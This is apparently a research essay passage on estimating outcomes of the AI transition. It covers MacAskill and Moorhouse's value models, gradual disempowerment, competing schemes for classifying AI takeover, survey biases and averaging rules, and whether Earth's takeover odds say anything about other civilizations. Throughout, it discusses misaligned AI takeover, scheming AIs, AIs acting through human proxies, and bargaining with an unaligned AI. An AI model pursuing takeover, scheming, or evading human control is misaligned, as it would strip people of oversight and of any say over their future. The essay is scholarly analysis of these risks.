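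If S is 95% and F is 5%, the ratio is 361. If S is 80%, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk of catastrophe. But these ratios compare complete solutions to both problems, and nobody knows how to make the future perfect. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two problems deserve priority of roughly the same order.

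MacAskill's 10% is an average value, so it is easy to misuse when dividing probability among outcomes. His headline numbers are consistent with every surviving future achieving a tenth of its potential, but also with one in ten being perfect and the rest worthless. The first case would put a lot of probability on disappointing futures with no one clearly to blame, while the second would put most of it on nearly worthless futures.

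He and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays in the series, call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least 50% of the best feasible value, and a "eutopia" if it achieves at least 90%. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They measure value through gambles. If a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than getting some other future for certain, that other future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one.

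Their example of a future that might fail this test sounds appealing. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. Trade has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer. But a civilization that filled a galaxy could be billions of times larger than one confined to the solar system, and on some moral views that would make it billions of times better. The people in this future could also make mistakes that leave no one unhappy enough to complain. They might be wrong about what makes a life go well, treat conscious software as property, or let whoever reaches the stars first keep them.

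MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, so one mistake can greatly reduce it. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02 because of the single low score. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average result is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 6.5% as much as one at the 99.9th percentile.

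That fits MacAskill's estimate well, but it depends on choosing five factors and treating them as independent. With two independent factors the average result is 0.25, and with ten it is about 0.001. If the five factors always had the same score, the average would be one sixth, or 17%, even though no factor had improved. A civilization wise enough to treat digital minds well would presumably also be better than most at sharing out the galaxy, so the real relationship between the factors should lie somewhere between independence and perfect agreement.

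People could also reach a very good future by deliberately aiming for it, even if few possible futures are that good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that most of those in power probably wouldn't come to share the right values. Much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health, which is useful on almost any view of what makes life good. With better technology, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want could each remake life to suit their theory, and the results might have little in common. Superintelligent advisers could settle factual disputes, but people who start from different values might still disagree.

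Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is more promising. Someone who wants a pleasant life near home might give up distant galaxies to someone with plans for them, so a minority with good values could shape most of the universe. Even so, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* calls a near-best future very unlikely by default. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised that to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5% to 10% after closer analysis.

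*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1 and so can never give a negative result, although a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing. This matters because the estimate is so low. A 5% chance of a future as bad as the best feasible one is good would take five points off the average, reducing MacAskill's lower estimate to zero. MacAskill says that such futures may deserve top priority on some views, but he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of terrible things, which the series mostly leaves aside.

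Another critic argued that if good outcomes are extremely fragile, the case for trying to make them more likely is weaker. If a hundred factors all have to go right and we fix one, any of the other ninety-nine could still ruin the outcome. The largest gains would then come from preventing disasters, such as a mad dictatorship, in worlds that were already heading somewhere good. MacAskill answered that this is right for a hundred factors but may not be for five. He also agreed that more is at stake in worlds where different people converge on good values, which restores some of the priority he had taken away from preventing catastrophe.

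The low percentages can also mislead. As *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could be today's world with all the harm and pain removed. *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* includes a middle outcome in which AI follows normal human values, and treats it as adding almost nothing to expected value compared with utopia. One reader replied that such an AI sounded like a big win.

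That reader's reaction is understandable. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say their view isn't intuitively obvious, since it implies that we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who finds that absurd probably doesn't value the future in proportion to its size, and would put Flourishing far higher than 10% while predicting the same events.

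### Many powers, or nobody in charge

Humanity could also lose control of its future gradually, without an AI takeover. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, the need for people disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its voters, and richer AI companies have more money to influence the state. People could lose their say over all of these institutions within a few decades, even if no AI disobeyed an order or planned a coup.

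Two people who discussed the paper on LessWrong disagreed about how likely this is. The more optimistic one thought it would be much less likely if AIs refrained from blatant lying and tampering, if they didn't get strong property rights before they were fully aligned, and if there was no major global war. Humans would then still own the AIs and notice what was happening, politicians could change the rules, and people could choose what to watch and read.

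The other, who gave the combined 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, doubted that noticing would be enough. AI companies already keep developing the technology despite the dangers they describe, because a competitor would otherwise get there first. An AI without legal rights could still act through a human who lent it a bank account. And people might enjoy AI-made culture so much that they didn't mind how it was changing them. The optimist found this hard to reconcile with how prosperous the world is, since prosperity also takes a lot of coordination.

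The optimist still assigns a 20% chance to AIs that scheme and a 10% chance to serious unintended misbehaviour, even with efforts at prevention. If those outcomes don't overlap, the first condition has a 30% chance of failing.

The 40% does not separate futures with one dominant power from futures with many. Gradual disempowerment can happen among competing companies and states with nobody in charge, whereas extreme concentration of power puts one person or a few people in charge of everything. A country that defeats all its rivals may still divide power internally. The optimist thought that a Chinese victory in the AI race would almost certainly concentrate power and that an American victory was less likely to. A third participant replied that a dominant nation's behaviour depends more on its advantage than on which country it is.

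Estimates that do address the number of powers are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and different periods. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a 25% probability to a multipolar world that avoids catastrophe, while Bostrom calls a singleton "more likely than not".

Other schemes leave out the number of powers. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), sort futures by how far AI advances and how people fare. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. Humans still direct powerful AI in Futurama and AI-Dystopia, but use it well only in Futurama. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the AIs are in effect a superintelligent alien race. They act as benevolent gods in Singularia and have no need of humanity in Paperclipalypse. One AI or many rival AIs could bring about either of these last two worlds.

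In Aaronson and Barak's Singularia, the AIs' benevolence may come from careful design or may be a by-product of their human origins. Soares's estimates give the second almost no probability. Aaronson and Barak include no world between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, so a superintelligence that cares about people a little has to be counted under one or the other.

### A solar system for humanity, and a balance between states

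The AI in Finnveden's solar-system utopia is such a case. The opposite difficulty arises if several states each have a superintelligence that reliably obeys them, and no state can defeat the others. No AI has taken over and humans control everything, though they may not agree about anything. Applying the published definitions to both cases gives these results.

| Scheme | An AI takes over but leaves humans a solar system | A stable balance among AIs loyal to different states |
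|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover that most people survive | None of the listed disasters, unless the states ruin the future some other way |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Survival, because the AI's goals spare humanity | Survival |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Existential catastrophe, because humanity loses power | Multipolar success |
| Soares and Bensinger | Probably Unconscious Meh, if the AI fills the rest with nothing of value | Almost any grade, depending on what the states do with the stars |
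| MacAskill | Failure to survive, because humanity is permanently disempowered | Survival, with anything from very little to most of the possible value |
| Aaronson and Barak | Singularia for the people living in it, although the AI may not need them | Futurama or AI-Dystopia |
| Barak, 2026 | Bad, because AI controls humanity | Bad if a few unelected people control the AIs |

MacAskill's answer to the first case is the strangest, because billions of people could live in bliss for billions of years and still count as not having survived. His definition mentions permanent disempowerment, but the scale of the loss would lead to the same result, because a solar system is a negligible part of what humanity could have had. If the same people had kept control and chosen to stay in the solar system, they would be no better off, yet MacAskill would probably classify that future as survival with very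 low Flourishing.

Forecasters who agree on the probability of every outcome can still report different headline figures if they classify the first case differently. Suppose two forecasters both give 20% to takeovers that kill everyone and 10% to takeovers that leave humans a solar system, and expect no other disasters. The one who uses Christiano's categories reports a 30% chance of takeover. The one who follows Cappelen and colleagues reports a 20% chance of destruction and counts the other 10% as success.

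The schemes mostly count the balance between states as a case where humanity has avoided disaster, but they leave most of the outcome open. Each AI is aligned with its makers, so the case belongs under "aligned" and "many powers" in the grid. A citizen of one state might reasonably call it mixed, since their values shape only part of the future and those of a rival they detest shape another part.

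How good this world is would depend on what the states did with their independence. They could trade, which Forethought considers the most likely route to a mostly great future. They could also threaten each other with things that neither wants, or race to claim space. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a settled solar system may be easy to defend, so whoever arrives first could keep it for good. Even if the balance between states on Earth held for a few decades, most of the galaxy might then end up belonging to whichever state launched its probes first.

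## How the question and the averaging change the numbers

Forecasters who publish their own breakdowns choose the categories, while survey respondents have to use the ones in the questionnaire. The choice of categories changes the answers, even from people who know the subject well. Researchers then average the answers, and different averaging methods can produce quite different results.

### The pull towards equal shares

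If you ask people how likely it is that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, most think of two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. If you ask how likely it is that the week's hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven, and they give lower answers even though the event is the same. Psychologists call this partition dependence. People start by giving every option they have in mind an equal probability, and then adjust too little.

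Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated the effect in 2003, and Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans. In the first of those studies, 49% of people given the "which day" wording answered with the equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of those given the yes-or-no wording. To test whether "which" questions simply lower every answer, Fox and Rottenstreich also asked whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday. Five days out of seven is 71%, so here the full list of days should raise the answers, and it did. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the yes-or-no wording and the second is for the full list.

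| | Equal shares | Answers in 2003 | Answers in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day (mean) | 50% / 14% | no separate figure | 32% / 27% |
| The hottest day is a weekday (mean) | 50% / 71% | 61% / 72% | 57% / 67% |
| A candidate gets one of ten jobs, out of 100 applicants (median) | 50% / 10% | 40% / 23% | 70% / 50% |
| Share who bet that one stock out of thirty would rise the most | 50% / 3% | 23% / 11% | 21% / 24% |

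Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects. They found no effect in the bets or in a question asking for a number about the same stock. But the effect replicated well in the job question, even though participants had read part of a recommendation letter and so had information besides the number of options.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found in five studies that the bias toward giving each listed outcome an equal probability weakens as people know more about the subject. Leading experts in decision analysis, who design such questions professionally, still show it. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* suggests that the bias affects market prices too.

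*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a 2023 model of how people arrive at probabilities, offers a reason why knowledge helps. In the model, people call examples to mind and count them, but they add a starting allowance that is the same for every option. If the allowance is one example per option, and *k* of the *n* examples fit the option in question, then with *M* options on the list:

estimate = (k + 1) / (n + M)

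Suppose people estimate a probability by counting the futures they can imagine, after adding one for each option in the question. Somebody who imagines ten futures, one of which is an AI takeover, answers 2/12, or 17%, if takeover is one of two options, and 2/16, or 12.5%, if it is one of six. Somebody who imagines a hundred futures with ten takeovers answers 10.8% or 10.4%, so the number of options hardly changes the answer. It's hard to know which of these people an AI specialist resembles, because specialists have read many stories about AI transitions but nobody has seen one.

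### Naming the parts

Answers also depend on how fully the question describes an event. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a description listing the parts usually gets a higher probability than one naming only the whole. In one experiment, people gave a 58% chance that an American's death was from a natural cause. Others gave separate estimates of 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73% for the same deaths.

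People may take the mention of cancer as a hint that cancer is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit gave no hint about the answer, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100.

Doctors do the same thing with patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average gave the last option 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on the list, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Equal shares would have been 33% and 17%, which is uncomfortably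 close. (The match isn't perfect. Equal shares would have put "none of the above" at 33% on the short list, well below the doctors' 50%.)

In another experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. So people overestimate an outcome because they neglect alternatives that nobody has described to them, not simply because the question is about that outcome. This neglect has little effect when there are only two possibilities.

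If a pollster asked one group about AI takeover, another about AI-driven war and a third about misuse, their estimates would therefore probably add up to more than a fourth group's estimate for AI catastrophe as a whole. The gap might be smaller if the pollster asked how many of 100 possible futures end each way, because Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people estimated frequencies rather than probabilities.

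### Six boxes on a form

The 2020 survey of AI specialists had six options, so an equal split would give each 16.7%. The average probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 15% and 18%. The group averages therefore appear to contain little information beyond the number of options.

Their individual answers were far from an equal split, though. Of the respondents, 77% gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% gave 5% or less to at least two. Suppose each answer is a blend of what the person really believes and the equal share of 16.7%. If the equal share made up more than 30% of the blend, it alone would put every scenario above 5%. So on this assumption, the equal share made up at most 30% of the blend for about three-quarters of the respondents.

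Averages near 16.7% can also arise without any pull toward that figure. If the specialists had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, every average would have been exactly 16.7%. We can't tell from the averages alone whether the specialists were all guessing or were all sure but disagreed with one another.

Partition dependence is more worrying when somebody adds the options together. Three of the six options were kinds of AI takeover, so equal shares would give takeover 50%, which is also the total the median respondent gave it. With a single takeover option next to war, misuse and "other", the equal share would have been 25%. A respondent who believed 50%, but whose answer put 30% weight on the equal share, would then have written 42.5%. Multiplying that by the 25% from the 2026 summit gives 10.6% for takeover, instead of the 12.5% that came from the original share.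 This difference is smaller than the uncertainty about what either group meant, but it comes entirely from how the form divided the options.

The doctors gave too little probability to illnesses that nobody had named, but the AI specialists gave the catch-all "other" a mean of 25%, more than any named scenario. They may have had other disasters in mind. If they also underestimated unnamed possibilities, as the doctors did, a longer list of named scenarios would have taken even more probability away from the five famous scenarios.

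A pull toward equal shares might also explain part of the gap between two means in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment and 9% for "extremely bad", the worst of five grades. The equal share is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 20% for one grade in five. If the pull caused the whole gap, the equal share had a weight of 24% in each answer, and the underlying belief was about 5.5%. This calculation is surely too simple, since "extremely bad" and "extinction or disempowerment" are different events. But it suggests that the yes-or-no question could exaggerate people's fears quite a lot, and the five-grade question a little.

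Chains of yes-or-no steps also tend to lower the probability of the outcome at the end. Someone who has no idea and answers 50% at every step gets 25% after two steps and 1.6% after six. Cappelen and colleagues put doom at the end of a chain of four failures, and a well-known calculation puts it at the end of six claims, whose probabilities multiply to 5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead multiply the probabilities of the things that have to go right, so excellent futures look rare in their model. A reader who finds both results convincing could try each calculation the other way round, with the opposite outcome at the end of the chain.

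### Averaging two experts who disagree

Suppose one expert gives 80% to an aligned outcome and 10% each to misaligned and mixed outcomes, while a second gives 80% to misaligned and 10% each to aligned and mixed. The arithmetic average adds the two numbers for each outcome and halves the sum, which gives 45% aligned, 45% misaligned and 10% mixed. The geometric average multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, which gives 28.3, 28.3 and 10. These add up to only 66.6, so each is divided by that total, making the final figures 42.5% aligned, 42.5% misaligned and 15% mixed.

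| | Aligned | Misaligned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second expert | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Arithmetic average | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Geometric average, rescaled | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

Both experts gave a mixed outcome 10%, but its geometric average is 15% after rescaling. Taking the geometric average lowers the probabilities of the outcomes on which the experts disagree. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% then moves part of what those outcomes lost to the mixed outcome, the only one on which the experts agree.

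The arithmetic average suits somebody who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. If they toss a coin to decide whom to believe, a mixed outcome has a 10% chance either way, because both experts give it 10%. Merging categories also leaves the arithmetic average for aligned unchanged. If misaligned and mixed become a single category, "not aligned", that average is still 45%, but the geometric average for aligned drops from 42.5% to 40%, although neither expert has changed their mind. Geometric averaging therefore introduces partition dependence even when the experts' own estimates have none.

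The argument for the geometric average is that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are averaged. Suppose some evidence is twice as likely to appear if AI is going to be aligned as it is otherwise. Arithmetic averaging puts the probability of aligned AI at 62% if the forecasts are averaged before the update, but at 54% if each expert updates first. The geometric average gives 60% either way. This consistency is useful to anyone who wants to treat a panel as one forecaster and keep revising its forecast as evidence arrives.

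Neither rule is right if the experts have separate evidence. If both began with equal odds on all three outcomes and then learned entirely different things, their numbers should be multiplied without taking the square root. That gives 47% each for aligned and misaligned outcomes and 6% for a mixed one. The same two experts' estimates can therefore support 6%, 10% or 15% for a mixed outcome, depending on how much of their evidence they share. The 6% is the hardest to defend because people who work on AI risk have mostly read the same essays, so their evidence overlaps.

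The choice of rule matters much more when the numbers are small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament, the worried group put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If we treat the groups as two experts, the arithmetic average is about 10% and the geometric average is 1.7%. A single answer of zero also makes the whole geometric average zero. In the tournament itself, seven people gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, so the geometric average of all the answers would have been zero. Without those seven, the middle 90% of answers still ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

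Most pollsters report medians, which limits the effect of zeros and very high estimates, but the medians for the different outcomes may not add up to 100%, as happened in the 2020 survey.

### Who gets asked

Among the recent surveys of overall risk, the one from the 2026 summit on existential security had the highest median, at 25%. Several readers objected that people who think AI is safe don't become leaders in AI safety. The organisers had themselves described their respondents as self-selected and probably skewed towards people who already thought these risks needed dedicated work.

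Selection of this kind can raise a median even if no one reasons badly. Suppose a thousand people study the arguments and their estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, with a median of 20%. If only those with estimates above 15% go on to work in the field, the median in a survey of the field would be 27.5%.

One critic argued that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular circle, gave them memos by some of its most prominent members, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people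 had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

Another reader cared less about the average attendee than about whether the summit had included the strongest critics of the consensus, from groups such as pause campaigners and academic machine learning researchers. This reader didn't know who had attended, so they guessed that the summit would score somewhere in the middle.

The objection is a good one, but excluding everyone who takes the danger seriously would also skew the sample. AI Impacts chose its respondents by their publications, which avoids picking people for their worries. But people who think AI will kill everyone are presumably less keen to spend their careers building it, so the survey's median of 5% for roughly the same event is probably low, just as the summit's is probably high. There isn't a neutral group to ask instead, because people with no stake in the subject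 haven't thought about it either.

Selection also narrows the range of opinion. Half of the summit's respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, half of the corresponding dates for full automation of human work fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. The definitions differ, and AI improved greatly between the two surveys, but neither seems enough to explain why the summit's range is so much narrower. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into the problem of misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. The overall lean towards fewer resources was very slight, so inviting a few more people who expected AGI early could have reversed it.

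Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, extends the objection to the arguments. People who worry about AI have spent years looking for reasons to worry and passing on the best ones, while hardly anyone has had a motive to look as hard for reasons to relax. A newcomer who weighs the arguments fairly could still come away too alarmed, because much more work has gone into the arguments for worry. Sempere accepts that the risk is important but objects to estimates like 80% by 2070, which also rely on long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts.

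The history of an argument is a fair reason to distrust extreme confidence, and to pay more attention to critics who know the arguments well than their number alone would justify. But it is hard to know how to adjust for that history, because it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Someone who has found no flaw in the argument can't just subtract ten percentage points from their estimate to account for replies nobody has written.

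### Whether the numbers hold still

A person's own estimate can change from one day to the next. Christiano gave his estimates to "0.5 significant figures", which allowed for overnight changes that roughly halve or double the odds. A change of that size could move his 22% for takeover to anywhere from 12% to 36%. That range includes Alexander's 20% and Shlegeris's 35%, so the three might not disagree at all, or their estimates might rank differently a week later.

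Small differences between forecasters therefore mean very little, and close agreement may not mean much either. Another writer on AI risk published a breakdown with 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of every kind and 36% for things going fine. The remaining 33% went to a category labelled "???", for uncertainty too deep to put odds on. Many of these numbers were close to Christiano's, and the writer guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. That seems right to me. If everyone who is worried but unsure gives a number between 20% and 40%, their agreement shows a shared sense of what number such a person should give.

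In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would converge if they talked for long enough. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This was the follow-up with the 20% and 0.12% figures, and the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed. The worried participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. They looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change someone's mind about the risk by 2100.

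Neither group moved much towards the other, so ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement. Resolving even one of the best cruxes they found would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. By the participants' own estimates, then, most of the disagreement would remain whatever happened by 2030. The project included only 22 people, chosen because their views were far apart, so it can't show how discussion affects forecasters who start closer together.

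The two groups came much closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 had differed by a factor of about 170. When they were asked about the next thousand years, and about a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Some of the convergence comes from the wider definition, but a good part of the original dispute seems to have been about how soon AI could do something terrible. The final outcome of an AI transition could come after 2100, but hardly any of the other surveys looked that far ahead.

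## Whether one planet's odds give a share of civilizations

Nearly all of these forecasts are about a single planet, but a cooperator interested in ECL needs the share of all civilizations that end up under misaligned AI. The obvious shortcut is to reuse the number for Earth:

1. My credence that misaligned AI will take over on Earth is *p*.
2. Other civilizations are like ours in the ways that matter.
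3. So misaligned AI takes over in about a share *p* of them.

A looser version of this reasoning turns up in popular writing. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact with alien civilisations* starts from what could go wrong here, such as rival nations handing power to competing autonomous systems that then fight a war. It ends with a typical lifespan of under a hundred years for technological civilizations in general. (The AIs die in that war too, so the result would be an empty universe, not one full of misaligned AI.)

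The first step is already a problem because *p*, a forecaster's probability for Earth, depends on local facts, such as how closely the leading companies are racing each other, whether the United States and China might agree on a pause, and how much anyone spends on safety. Greenblatt's estimates run from 7% to 75% depending on how much effort people make. To estimate the odds for civilizations in general, forecasters would have to work out what they would have believed before learning these facts. This is hard because nobody has formed an opinion about AI takeover without knowing some of them.

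A forecaster who gives Earth a 30% chance of losing control of its AI can't conclude that 30% of civilizations lose control of theirs, even if other civilizations really are like ours. The Principal Principle in philosophy is roughly that if you know the chance of an event is 30%, your credence in it should be 30%. Similarly, if you knew that exactly 30% of civilizations lose control of their AI, and had no reason to think Earth unusual, you should give Earth 30%. But you can't infer the share from your credence. You might also give Earth 30% because you think there's a 30% chance that every civilization loses control and a 70% chance that none does.

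Let θ be the share of civilizations that succeed, meaning only that misaligned AI doesn't take over. If Earth is a typical civilization, your credence that Earth succeeds should equal the expected value of θ, which is the average of the possible shares weighted by how likely you think each one is. Knowing this average is useful, but much less informative than knowing θ.

### A thousand copies of one bridge

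Someone who knows nothing about engineering might give a new bridge a 50% chance of holding a forty-tonne lorry. If a thousand copies were built from the same drawings, that person should expect nearly all to hold or nearly all to collapse, rather than five hundred to hold. The 50% reflects that person's ignorance about which would happen.

Soares has made this objection about Earth's future, using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality (an Everett branch), and some branches carry more weight than others. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance might picture it succeeding in 20% of the branches that start from today. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quotes Soares's answer that these are different claims, and that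 the result from the current position is probably "grossly overdetermined". Soares doesn't know whether humanity will succeed, but he suspects that almost all of the branches end the same way, like the copies of the bridge.

His illustration was a humanity that would need 75 lucky coin tosses in a row to win. It would succeed in one branch out of about 4 × 10²², by weight. Soares later explained that he hadn't estimated the 75. He picked it because the survivors would then be too rare to buy even a single star for the losers, which was what the two of them were arguing about. (Matolcsi hopes that a misaligned AI might spare humans in return for a reward from humans who succeeded elsewhere.)

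Matolcsi doubts that the probability is nearly that low, and also asks why the branches must start now. The argument concerns civilizations roughly similar to ours, which could include versions of Earth that separated from this one 200 years ago. Soares accepts that an earlier start makes a big difference. Fifty years is long enough for quantum accidents to change which people are born, and he thinks it very likely that 75 well-chosen accidents that far back could turn a doomed world into a successful one. He thinks it very likely that they couldn't if the branches start when self-replicating factories are already on the move. The share of branches in which humanity succeeds therefore depends on the starting date.

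Greenblatt and Matolcsi also argued that Soares's career is inconsistent with believing in such extreme overdetermination. Greenblatt supposed that the risk of takeover would be higher by one in ten billion without Soares, since his career would be a strange choice if his effect were much smaller. Whether Soares or some sibling was born depended on a quantum accident a few decades ago. A single accident can therefore change the risk by one in ten billion, almost four trillion times one in 2⁷⁵. Even over a shorter period, ten or so accidents could decide whether he loses a week's work to illness, and by the same reasoning losing that week would raise the risk by about one in ten trillion.

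I don't think this clever argument works against what Soares said. The one in ten billion is an average over everything he is unsure about. It could come entirely from a one-in-a-million possibility that the world is finely balanced and his work changes the odds by one in ten thousand, while in every other case his work changes nothing. Soares gave a similar answer. He said his choices matter in the worlds where survival is sensitive to them, which is compatible with most doomed worlds being thoroughly doomed. Greenblatt had already conceded that his argument was "a bit messy" because it averaged in this way. Soares guessed that it would take more than 75 accidents to save a doomed Earth starting from today, but admitted that he hadn't thought about it in detail.

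### Bridges by different engineers

The objection is considerably weaker for other planets, because they aren't copies of Earth. If a thousand engineers each build a bridge, and half of the engineers are competent, about five hundred of the bridges will hold, even though there is nothing random about whether any particular bridge is strong enough.

Greenblatt described planets in this position. Each gives itself a 50% chance of takeover, but with more thought could find that its real chance is 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. If half the planets would find the higher chance, half of all civilizations fail, even though each outcome was practically certain. The outcome can therefore be overdetermined on each planet while the share across planets stays steady. A cause that the planets have in common, like the shared drawings for the bridges, makes the share itself uncertain.

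Mathematics and physics could plausibly be such a cause, because they are the same everywhere. If the easiest way to build a very capable mind nearly always gives it goals its makers didn't intend, that's probably true in other galaxies too. But politics and biology differ from planet to planet. Someone who thinks AI takeover is mostly a technical question should therefore expect civilizations to succeed or fail together, while someone who thinks it depends on how well a species can cooperate should expect some to succeed and others to fail.

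Two extreme cases show how much this matters.

- Case A: exactly half of all civilizations succeed, so θ is 0.5 for certain.
- Case B: θ is either 0.99 or 0.01, with equal probability.

Before anyone knows how Earth turns out, both give it a 50% chance. Now suppose Earth fails. In Case A this gives no information about anyone else, so the expected share of successes stays at 50%. In Case B, failure would have been very surprising if θ were 0.99 and unsurprising if it were 0.01, so the probability that θ is 0.99 falls from 50% to 1%. The expected share becomes

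0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198

or about 2%. In general, if θ has mean μ and variance σ², the expected share after Earth's failure is

μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

and after Earth's success it is μ + σ² / μ. The variance measures how widely the possible values of θ are spread, so the more unsure we are about the share, the more our own result changes our view of everybody else's.

The same arithmetic applies to a second disagreement between Soares and Greenblatt, about civilizations that look roughly as competent as ours. Greenblatt put the chance of takeover here at 35%. He thought that even in the worst tenth of possible situations, 30% of the worlds in a similar position would avoid takeover, though he said he hadn't considered this very carefully. He took Soares's estimate to be about 85%, and argued that even someone with that view should expect more than one in a thousand similar civilizations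 to keep control in the worst tenth of cases.

Soares was less sure, because he thought there was a decent chance that the failures are "hypercorrelated", meaning that if we fail, nearly all civilizations that look like ours do too. Much of his pessimism is about worlds where a far more competent civilization could handle the problem but Earth isn't close, and where others in Earth's position wouldn't be close either.

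The next table compares these views with Cases A and B. Greenblatt's row uses 30% as the average for his worst tenth and a single share for the other nine-tenths, which must be about 69% for the overall average to be 65%. Soares didn't give a distribution, so his row uses an invented one similar to his view, with a 15% chance that 99% of similar civilizations succeed and an 85% chance that only one in a thousand do. The last column shows the correlation between two civilizations' results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

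| | Expected share of successes | After Earth fails | After Earth succeeds | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: half succeed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Every share from 0 to 100% equally likely | 50% | 33% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Case B: nearly all or nearly none succeed | 50% | 2% | 98% | 0.96 |
| Greenblatt | 65% | 61% | 67% | 0.06 |
| A view like Soares's | 15% | 0.3% | 98% | 0.98 |

After a success on Earth, the pessimist in the bottom row expects more successes on other planets than Greenblatt does. So their estimates for Earth, 85% and 35%, are a poor guide to what, given that success, each would expect elsewhere.

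Neither of them had much evidence for the correlation. Greenblatt's 6% seems low to me because much of the difficulty is technical and therefore shared, but 98% requires almost every similar civilization to have the same outcome. Civilizations that look equally competent can still differ in luck, how long they take, and who is in charge.

### When the average is enough

For some purposes, the expected value of θ is enough. If there are a million civilizations, the expected number of successes is 500,000 in both Case A and Case B. A donor who wants to know how many misaligned AIs a gift would benefit on average, and who cares equally about each additional one, can also ignore the spread of θ.

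The chance that at least one civilization succeeds depends on more than the average. With ten civilizations, that chance is 99.9% in Case A but about 55% in Case B. With a thousand, at least one success is practically certain in both cases, because even a 1% success rate produces about ten successes. But if Case B's bad possibility were a success rate of exactly zero, the chance would stay at 50% however many civilizations there were.

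*Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* considers a proposal to deliberately make history go differently in different Everett branches. This would replace uncertainty about one outcome, good or bad, with near-certainty of a mixture, which could appeal to someone who mainly wants humanity to exist somewhere. The essay argues that there are so many branches that some very likely survive anyway. It adds that anyone who seriously fears none will survive should be so unsure how many will that the scheme has only a tiny chance of raising the number from zero to one.

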